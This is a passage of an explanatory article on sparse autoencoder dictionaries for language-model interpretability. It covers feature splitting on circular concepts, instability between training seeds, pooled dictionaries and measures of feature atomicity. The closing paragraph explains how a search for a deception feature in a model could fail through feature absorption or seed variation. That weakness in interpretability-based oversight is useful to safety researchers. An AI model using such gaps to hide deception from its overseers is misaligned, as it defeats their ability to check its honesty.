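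sin²(180°/k)

times the squared length of the vector. That is 15 percent with 8 directions and 4 percent with 16. Each feature might have a sensible label, such as "early afternoon", but none of them would represent the time of day, and a circuit graph would show one concept as many nodes. The circular order would be visible only in how the directions lie relative to one another.

Curved concepts can also make dictionaries trained from different seeds differ. If vectors fill the circle evenly, rotating all 8 directions by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Usha Bhalla and others, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which argues that concepts with several dimensions can have several valid sets of features, so differences between runs are to be expected. But a simple circle alone could not produce many unstable features.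 With 8 directions, each direction in a second run would be within 22.5 degrees of one in the first, a similarity of at least 0.92, which counts as a match. Runs can differ more on shapes that extend through more dimensions.

### What better designs can fix

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the general features to work without the specific ones. To get more repeatable features, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on interpretability (0.850 compared with 0.818) and on probing with one feature (0.673 compared with 0.656). The method requires several full training runs, and the further training made some features less repeatable again. Features that vary between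 runs therefore seem to help with reconstruction, so they are probably not just noise.

Zhang and Wang instead define atomic relative to an explanation. A feature is atomic if the explanation assigns influence to it directly, without dividing it further. A good dictionary then has to meet five criteria: every concept has a feature, no concept has more than one, no feature stands for several concepts, no feature is dead, and only a few features are active on any input. A dictionary with fewer features than concepts has to omit or mix some concepts, while one with too many will contain dead or duplicate features.

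Their measure of whether features have one meaning, DAME, takes into account how much each feature contributes. A feature's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation:

dominance of feature i = f_i / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

If the coefficients are 6, 3 and 1, the dominances are 60, 30 and 10 percent. The most dominant features were less interpretable and more redundant, meaning that other features had nearly the same decoder direction.

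They also point out a weakness in tests that sample text at random. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so it can't show whether an explanation that mentions only Socrates is wrong.

The criteria for matching features to concepts depend on a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. In the example with colours and shapes, the six simple features meet the criteria if the list contains colours and shapes, and the nine compound features meet them if it contains coloured shapes. The criteria also do not require features to recur between runs. A dictionary that meets all five criteria provides good units for a particular explanation, but the model might not be built from those units.

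For many purposes, a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. If suppressing a group of features makes a model answer 98 instead of 95, that is a fact about the model, even if another seed would have produced a different group. Two dictionaries can both support correct predictions about interventions, just as two bases can both describe the same vector.

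Claims about everything a model represents require a complete list of features, each active whenever its concept is present. Paulo and Belrose trace some of the early interest in SAEs to the hope that a full list would let researchers verify statements such as "a model will never lie". A search for deception with a single dictionary could fail because the dictionary lacks a feature that another seed would have found, or because a more specific feature has absorbed the relevant one in exactly the cases that matter.
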